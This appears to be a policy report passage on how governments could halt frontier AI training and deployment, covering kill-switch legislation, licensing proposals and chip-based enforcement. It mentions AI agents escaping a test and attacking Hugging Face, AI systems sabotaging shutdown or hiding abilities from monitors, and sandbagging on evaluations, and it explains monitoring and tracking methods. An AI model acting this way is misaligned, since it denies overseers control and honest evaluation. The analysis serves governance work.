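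The Constitution also generally entitles a company to a hearing before the government acts against it, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop work at dangerous surface mines. A law on AI training could probably work in much the same way, so the United States mainly lacks a statute, rather than the constitutional power to pass one.

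### China's existing rules

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, which lets the authorities intervene before release. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

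The rules do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they leave out training, much as the EU's rules do. But this gap probably restricts Chinese officials less than a similar one would restrict American officials. The Chinese government has many informal ways to pressure a domestic company, which would find it much harder than an American company would to challenge its government in court.

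### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill covers companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, together with their affiliates. A system counts as powerful if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At the October price of $2.74 per hour for an H100 chip, $100 million would buy about 36 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. As chips get cheaper, a training run of the same size could fall below the limit, though the bill requires officials to update the definitions every year.

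These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The agency would also have to consider a series of milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

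The secretary of homeland security could order any of the required actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
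- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, if necessary by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

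Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. By comparison, Anthropic reportedly pays about $41 million a day to use the Colossus 1 cluster. A company in a close race might decide it could afford a few weeks of fines. The government could then ask a court to order compliance, which would be harder to ignore.

The bill does not mention training runs. Its powers apply to an AI system that a company has "developed" and makes available to others, which hardly fits a model still in training. The provision on slowing a system mentions the compute allocated to it, and officials might use this to limit further training of a released model. They would have a much weaker case for limiting the training of a new model that nobody outside the company had used.

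The emergency power might not have covered the two cases its sponsors cited as reasons for the bill. All four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped the controlled environment, but OpenAI could reasonably disagree. In the Fable 5 case, nobody reported deaths, damage or loss of control of the kind the bill requires. The printed text is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which may explain part of the mismatch.

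AI-safety groups welcomed the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

A proposed amendment in the UK would instead give the government an emergency power to shut down data centres. Such an order would stop both training and inference, because both need the data centre's chips. The government would not have to show that a model was on the market, or decide whether the company's work counted as research.

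A shutdown could also cut off hospitals, banks and other customers who share the data centre but have nothing to do with AI, so officials would need to know which machines to switch off. It would not reach computers outside Britain, where most frontier training takes place, and a company with a copy of its latest checkpoint in another country could resume the run there. The power would be most useful against a dangerous system running on British machines.

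### Are the procedures fast enough?

One objection to any legal pause is that AI develops faster than the law can respond. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform more than 10^26 operations in about a month, and a company can release a finished model in minutes. Whether a government can act in time depends greatly on which procedure it uses.

| Procedure | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| US export-control order, Fable 5 | One day from Amazon's warning to the order, then about five hours to cut off access |
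| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | No waiting period; up to five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration |
| EU interim measures | No minimum period |
| EU response to an alert from its scientific panel | Two weeks to decide whether to act |
| EU fine | At least 21 days for the company's reply, and probably months in all |
| Ordinary US regulation | Often one to two years |
| EU AI Act | More than five years from proposal to enforcement of these rules |

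The emergency procedures are fast enough to stop a deployed model, and they would be fast enough to stop a training run if they covered one. An order in the second week of a month-long run would prevent more than half of it. Investigations and legislation are slow. For example, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

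Interim measures are meant to let a regulator suspend an activity before finishing its investigation, so that a slow investigation does less harm. Without them, the company can keep selling the model, or train its successor, until the investigation ends.

Regulators can also start work before a model is finished. Under the AI Act, developers have to tell the Commission once they realise that a model in progress will be among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers. If a company then used the model internally for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the Commission would have time to ask questions and prepare an order to keep the model off the market. The notice would be less useful for stopping the training run, since the Commission probably lacks the power to do that.

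A government that wants to be able to stop a training run would do better to pass the necessary law in advance. Even when a legislature acts quickly after a disaster, it can take longer than the month-long run in the example. Congress took more than six weeks to pass the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lawmakers in a hurry may also write a poor law.

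## How would licensing let a regulator stop development?

Under a licensing system, a regulator can stop AI development by withholding permission, without having to prove that anything is wrong. The United States, the EU and China do not require a licence to train a frontier model. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and two research groups proposed rules close to a licensing system, but only some of these rules would stop a training run already under way.

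### Permission compared with an order to stop

The main difference between a licence requirement and an order to stop is that a developer who needs a licence must wait until the regulator acts. In June 2026, Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to anyone until the Commerce Department ordered otherwise. If the United States had licensed releases, Anthropic would have had to wait for a decision, and Amazon's way around the safeguards might have become known before the launch rather than two days after it. The drawback is that a slow or timid regulator also delays harmless models.

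Some licensing systems set a deadline for the regulator. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Under a similar rule for training runs, officials could not block a company just by leaving its application unread, but they would have to find any problem with its plan within a month.

Licensing also makes an industry-wide pause simple to order, because the regulator only has to stop issuing licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing final licences for new reactors in August 2012, after a court rejected its analysis of how to store nuclear waste. The pause lasted two years, during which staff kept reviewing applications and existing reactors kept running. A similar AI pause would stop new training runs but leave existing models available to the public. To stop runs that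 already had a licence, the regulator would also need the power to suspend licences.

### Where a company might need permission

The earliest a government could require permission is when someone buys or rents large amounts of compute. Few companies sell the necessary chips, and checks built into the hardware could help with enforcement. But a licence to own chips does not control how the owner uses them, and most buyers want them for ordinary purposes.

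Requiring a licence to start a training run would address the danger more directly. The regulator would have no model to test yet, so it would have to judge the plan by the amount of compute, the security of the weights, and the behaviour of the company's previous model. A company that retrains its model several times a day, as Cursor does, could hardly apply each time, so it would need a licence for the whole process, similar to the FDA's change control plans.

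A government could also require a company to get permission before its own staff use a new model. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI. Many laws don't cover internal use. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under this definition, a duty that begins with deployment would never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

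Permission to release a model comes last. Testers get their best evidence at this stage because they can examine the finished model, but the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The company may also have used the model for months to develop the next one.

### The first proposals, in 2023

Licensing entered the debate soon after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In July, researchers led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, including some who worked for AI companies, proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing as one way to enforce them. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of models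 such as GPT-4.

Other proposals that year added emergency powers. A regulator could order one company to stop immediately, or begin a wider moratorium that the president and eventually Congress would have to confirm. Developers of clearly harmless systems, such as weather models, could use an application form to avoid the full licensing process.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a safety test, its developer should stop training and fine-tuning it, stop developing and releasing similar models, stop publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already in use. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume once the company had analysed the danger and met certain safety thresholds. They describe four ways to organise this: public pressure on each company, an agreement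 among companies, a shared auditor, or a law.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous is sufficient, or how similar a rival's model must be for the pause to apply to it. Legislators have mostly chosen milder rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest US state bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

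### Amodei's June proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before an airline can fly passengers in it, and can ground it later. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

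Under a framework that Anthropic (2026) published at the same time, an independent evaluator would see an AI company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. In one version, a government agency could act only if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

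Anthropic also suggested requiring the agency to go to court for these remedies, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Fines for skipping tests or failing to report incidents would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. None of the listed remedies stops a training run. Still, the plan went further than one OpenAI had published eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release.

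### The leaked draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government prohibit a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to report such a threat to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

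The draft was nearly the opposite of licensing. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

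Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that some ideas, such as pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. That is a fair point about pacing, but it does not explain why the draft was weaker than the company's own framework. In June, Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies at random.

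### The five principles of November

On November 30, Amodei (2026) went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

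Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and research with older models would continue during it. The pacing element would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels until the company made matching improvements in safety and security.

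Amodei still calls a general pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants democracies to build advanced AI first and thinks companies can build it safely. But under his proposal, a government could halt a particular training run for as long as its risks were unacceptable.

Anthropic also took some steps voluntarily, as experiments that it can end when it likes. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

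The waiting period would probably gain little time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still small because researchers can keep using an only slightly older model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reaches similar figures for slightly different milestones. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

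Congress could take up these ideas in 2027, when Democrats gain control of both chambers. A political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, but another thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside tester usually gets limited time with a model the company chooses to show, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei explained the reason for such access in September, writing that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could, for example, learn from internal messages that a company had trained a model to look safer in tests than it was.

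Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry. Parekh says he modelled the idea on bank supervision, in which government examiners work closely with the largest banks. But bank supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. A company can likewise ignore an embedded evaluator's criticism unless the evaluator reports to someone who can halt the work.

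Embedded evaluators would mostly solve the problem of verifying a pause. An evaluator who can see which jobs are running on a company's chips can tell whether a training run has stopped. They could still miss a job with a misleading name, or one on chips the company rents elsewhere, so whistleblower protections would remain important.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

About a week after the July open letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow development. They range from a complete halt in training, which needs almost no preparation, to a limit on risk, which needs a great deal.

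The halt would require companies to use their compute only to run models for outside customers, leaving any spare chips idle. Companies could not train new models, but they would keep earning money, so they would avoid much of the cost of an idle cluster. An inspector would only have to check whether the chips were serving customers, not judge whether a model was dangerous. The rule would also stop safety research that needs the companies' chips, but engineers could keep looking for more efficient ways to run models. The AI Futures Project sees the halt as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

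One such rule would divide each company's compute. At least 70 percent might go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for a new model. At the speed of the chips in the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months instead of one. A company with a million chips could still finish the same run in about two months, so the percentages would have to change as companies grew.

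The company would have to publish its safety research, including most of the code. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities work, but a company has little reason to pass off one as the other if its rivals can read the results. The company would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that other firms had generated with AI. Otherwise, the customers' 70 percent could help produce training material for the next model.

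Another option would be to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. A model completed in January could not help a company's researchers until October, and the public would probably have it first. Auditors would need to examine how staff used each model and decide which uses counted as AI research.

The last option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent per month, which it chose as the best the United States might manage without international cooperation. With three companies at that level, the combined risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months, which the group calls enormously high.

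A risk limit would reward companies for safer designs and let them move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But nobody has a reliable way to measure a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented event, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. By December, the group no longer favoured adopting a risk limit at present. Lifland writes that the group prefers caps on the compute companies use for AI research, and would like that research to pause as soon as possible.

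### The Institute for Progress's thresholds

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is more hopeful about the benefits of fast progress. It would prepare now but slow development only if a particular danger appeared. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making models and society safer.

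People who disagree about whether AI will ever speed up its own development can still agree to a rule that takes effect only if it does. But they also have to agree on how to measure the speed-up. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities rising faster with its Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If the rule's threshold were based on the rate of progress, these two measurements could have led to opposite decisions.

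IFP's plan describes how to design a rule but leaves the thresholds to later analysis, so officials could not enforce it yet. Most of its 23 recommendations are about preparation, such as giving the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What stops | Who checks | How it ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A failed danger test | Training, release and publication, at rivals too | Companies, an auditor or a regulator | Model meets safety thresholds | Public pressure, contract claims or fines |
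| Anthropic, June framework | Missing or flawed assessment, or a finding of significant risk | Release of further models; in extreme cases, access to existing ones | Independent evaluators and an agency | Company corrects the violation | Fines |
| Amodei, November | Unacceptable risk, or a new and much more capable model | Training, internal use or release; use of the new model in AI research | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Safety catches up, or 60 to 90 days pass | Refusal of permission |
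| AI Futures Project, full pause | Government decision | All training and internal use | Auditors and whistleblowers | Rules that allow training are ready | Left open |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Always in force | Training beyond the company's share | Auditors | Officials adjust the shares | Left open |
| AI Futures Project, model age | A model less than nine months old | Its use in AI research | Auditors | The model reaches the required age | Left open |
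| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated risk above the maximum | Whatever creates the excess risk | Several independent assessors | Estimate falls below the maximum | Left open |
| IFP | A type of automated research crosses a threshold | That type of research | Government, with better testing capacity | Safety work makes it acceptable to continue | Incentives |

### A test failed halfway through training

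Suppose a company is two months into a four-month training run. Its staff already use a checkpoint of the new model to write research code, while the public uses an older model. The company tests the checkpoint and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

Under coordinated pausing, the company would stop the run, postpone any similar runs it had planned and restrict the older model if it was similar enough. Its rivals would do the same with their own similar models. The company could later fine-tune the checkpoint to make it safer, since Alaga and Schuett include such fine-tuning in the investigation. Its staff would presumably have to stop using the checkpoint for research, because the scheme involves isolating the model.

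Under Anthropic's June framework, the training run could continue. The company would have to include the danger in its risk reports if staff kept using the model, and the agency could block the release two months later if the safeguards were still inadequate. The October draft would offer even less power to intervene, because a court would probably doubt that an unfinished model on a guarded server posed an imminent threat to 50 people.

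Amodei's November principles would let the government block both the training run and the staff's use of the checkpoint. If the government allowed the run to finish, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors. Lawmakers would need to apply the wait to checkpoints as well, or the company could do that research with a nearly finished model without breaking the rule.

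The AI Futures Project's full pause would have stopped the run whatever the test result. Its compute shares would have made the run smaller or slower, but they would stay the same after the failed test unless officials tightened them. Under the age rule, staff would have to stop using the checkpoint for research while the run continued. Under the risk limit, the assessors would raise their estimate if they thought the virus made an AI takeover more likely, and the company might satisfy them by locking away the checkpoint and improving its security.

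The Institute for Progress's plan sets a threshold for automated AI research, so a test about viruses might not trigger anything by itself. If the company had instead found that the checkpoint could run research projects without human help, the government would encourage it to use its chips and staff for something else. Of all these schemes, only coordinated pausing and the full pause would definitely stop the run. The November principles would leave the decision to officials, who would need a good process to make it quickly.

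### Who benefits from licensing?

Critics say that licensing invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small one cannot, so strict rules may protect it from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and said it was damaging start-ups. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of capture.

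Some of the evidence fits the accusation poorly. Blocking a release hurts the leading companies most, because they have the models a regulator would block, and Anthropic's proposals exempt small developers. The leaked draft bill supports a different complaint, that companies will use their influence to keep the rules weak. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, but he notes that the government had already targeted the company, which gave it a reason to want limits on government power.

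Amodei takes aviation as his model for regulation, but aviation also shows how an industry can weaken its regulator. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator that relies on evaluators chosen and paid by AI companies could make a similar mistake. In June, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them at random, which would reduce the risk.

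Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Anthropic sells the models it wants regulated, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of Amodei's November essay, though one morning's trading shows little. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown was genuine. On the other side, Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology start-ups. Parekh says Jensen Huang dissented from Amodei's September call to slow down, and Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

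### Can officials and tests tell which models are dangerous?

Regulators know less about a model than the company that built it. Amodei concedes this, and says that Anthropic supported only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Embedded evaluators would narrow the gap, and regulators would need much less expertise to apply a rule about compute shares or a model's age than to judge how dangerous a model is. Lifland accepts that officials will make contested decisions about which models to block, but prefers that to letting each company weigh the public's risks against its own profits.

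Testers with better access to a model can still miss dangerous abilities. Failing a test is fairly strong evidence that a model is dangerous, because the testers have seen it do something harmful. Passing is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have prompted the model in the right way. Users sometimes find abilities that the developer missed, and software added after release can create new ones. A licence based on passing tests should therefore be easy to suspend.

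The AI Futures Project warns that a company could also cheat by training a model to perform badly in official tests to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could often detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

The threshold matters as much as the quality of the test. If it is too low, the regulator will halt harmless work and companies will lose respect for the system, while if it is too high, the dangerous model will pass. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare because pauses are so disruptive, but they could not say how to balance that disruption against the harm of missing a real danger.

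### The burden on small developers

A compute threshold alone would no longer spare small firms. Anthropic's proposed framework applies to models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. At the chip speed and October rental price in the earlier examples, a run of that size needs about seven million chip-hours and costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The framework therefore covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

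Exempting developers below a compute threshold protects start-ups and university laboratories, but it would also exempt a small company that found a way to train a dangerous model with little compute. Anthropic recognises that the compute needed for such a model may fall, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities. A regulator could start with a short test for any developer above the compute threshold, and require the full process only for models that did alarmingly well in it.

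### Could companies agree to pause without a licence?

Even if the leading companies are willing to slow down, they may still need a regulator, because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Customers who pay more as a result can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept this as a justification for suppressing competition.

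A company can still slow down by itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't require anyone else's agreement, though it doesn't oblige OpenAI or Google to wait too. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor who works with several developers, might avoid some of the legal problems by telling each developer about a failed test and letting it decide for itself how to respond. But if the developers had all promised in advance to stop, a court might still find that they had made an unlawful agreement.

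The government can remove most of the antitrust risk. Companies that obey a law requiring them all to pause are not conspiring with each other. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such an agreement during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. No president has used one to slow AI development, and officials would have to show that the agreement served national defence.

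## How could chips and data centres be used to enforce a pause?

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so a government can enforce a pause by controlling them. It could start checking a few big companies on its own territory now, using sales records, inspectors and the power supply. Controls built into the chips would reach further, but most are still prototypes or proposals.

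### Why start with the chips?

Officials can count AI chips as they are manufactured, shipped, installed, powered and cooled, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another in minutes. Few companies can make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares their supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

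Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. The largest one operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, so a data centre of this size would be very hard to hide.

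This scarcity gives regulators some leverage. Belfield suggests that a government allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A company that broke the rules could keep its existing hardware but fall behind as its rivals bought newer chips. The longer governments wait, though, the more chips they will have to find. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months.

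### How a compute threshold works

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token. The chips perform about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the total for the largest version of Llama 3. This run would fall under a rule that starts at 10^25 operations but not one that starts at 10^26. To reach 10^26, a company would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

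Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. A model with a trillion weights that used 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text, which is below both limits. A regulator can therefore learn little from the size of a model's file about the compute used to train it.

The formula also leaves out later training on graded tasks. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that companies were getting more of their gains from such methods and from letting models reason for longer in use. A threshold written for the initial training on text could miss the source of a model's abilities. A clear rule would state which operations count toward the threshold.

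A pause that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed Anthropic to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so its compute test would also leave out most of the year's Claude models.

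This differs greatly from what people expected when they chose the number. In 2024, Belfield put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations and thought a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030. Yet some of the best models of 2026 took less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. Kaplan credits better methods for most of the recent gains in capability.

A regulator could instead set the limit at 10^25 operations, as the EU's AI Act does. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips can perform that many operations in about a month, while 10^26 would take 100,000 chips. Officials would have to watch clusters a tenth of the size, which draw perhaps 14 megawatts and are much easier to overlook. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less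 compute.

Officials also need a reliable way to find out how much compute a company has used. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on such estimates could halt training runs that were within the limit. The regulator would need access to the company's records or a trustworthy count from the chips.

### Finding the chips

Enforcing a pause would require a combination of controls. Some help officials find the chips, and others limit or reveal what the chips do.

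| Control | What it detects or prevents | Does it exist? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that go missing after sale | Makers have sales records, but there is no global register | Paperwork and inspections |
| Reports by cloud providers | Customers renting enough chips for a large run | Providers have billing records; Biden's reporting plan lost its basis in 2025 | Less privacy for customers |
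| Monitored sites | Large clusters that inspectors cannot see | Most computing power is already in large data centres, but without such monitoring | Small owners give up their own hardware |
| Location checks | Chips in a forbidden country | Demonstrated; Nvidia has a related tool | Engineering work and possible security flaws |
| Renewable licences | Use beyond a permitted amount | Proposed; Intel has related technology | Outages if a renewal fails |
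| Connection limits | Very large clusters | Possible with existing equipment | Slower legitimate work |
| Telling training from inference | Forbidden training on chips that may serve customers | Early prototypes | Inspectors see confidential work |
| Inspected power-off | All use of the chips | Possible now | All the income the chips would earn |

A register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, and later owners would report any sale or move. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* found no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Finding chips already sold would take more work.

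Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are gone. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Checking 300 chips might take a small team a day or two.

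Many AI developers rent their chips, and a register would show only the cloud company that owns them. That company could check who was renting a large cluster and why, much as banks check their customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also called for reports on large computing jobs for foreign customers and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples.

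Auditors could also check whether chips are in use without learning what they are computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle returns a solution late, it may be working on an unreported run. Because the auditor would see only the delay, the method would protect customers' secrets but reveal less than an inspection.

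These checks are easier if the chips are in fewer places. In the regime Barnett describes, owners would have to move any cluster above a certain size to a monitored data centre, where they could still use it over a network. He suggests that governments start now by restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Universities and small firms would lose some independence, and the largest cloud companies would gain customers, so the policy could strengthen companies that are already very powerful.

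### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200,000 kilometres per second. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Frankfurt could confirm this way that a chip was not in Shenzhen. The check couldn't identify the building the chip was in, and a late reply might only mean that the network was slow.

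Location tracking has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In July 2025, however, *Technical Requirements* gave location tracking built into hardware its lowest rating for technological readiness. Demonstrating tracking with a willing owner is much easier than building a system that works when the owner tries to fake the chip's location.

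The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exports of advanced American AI chips. The version introduced in the Senate gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. The draft allowed verification by facility inspections, company statements or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

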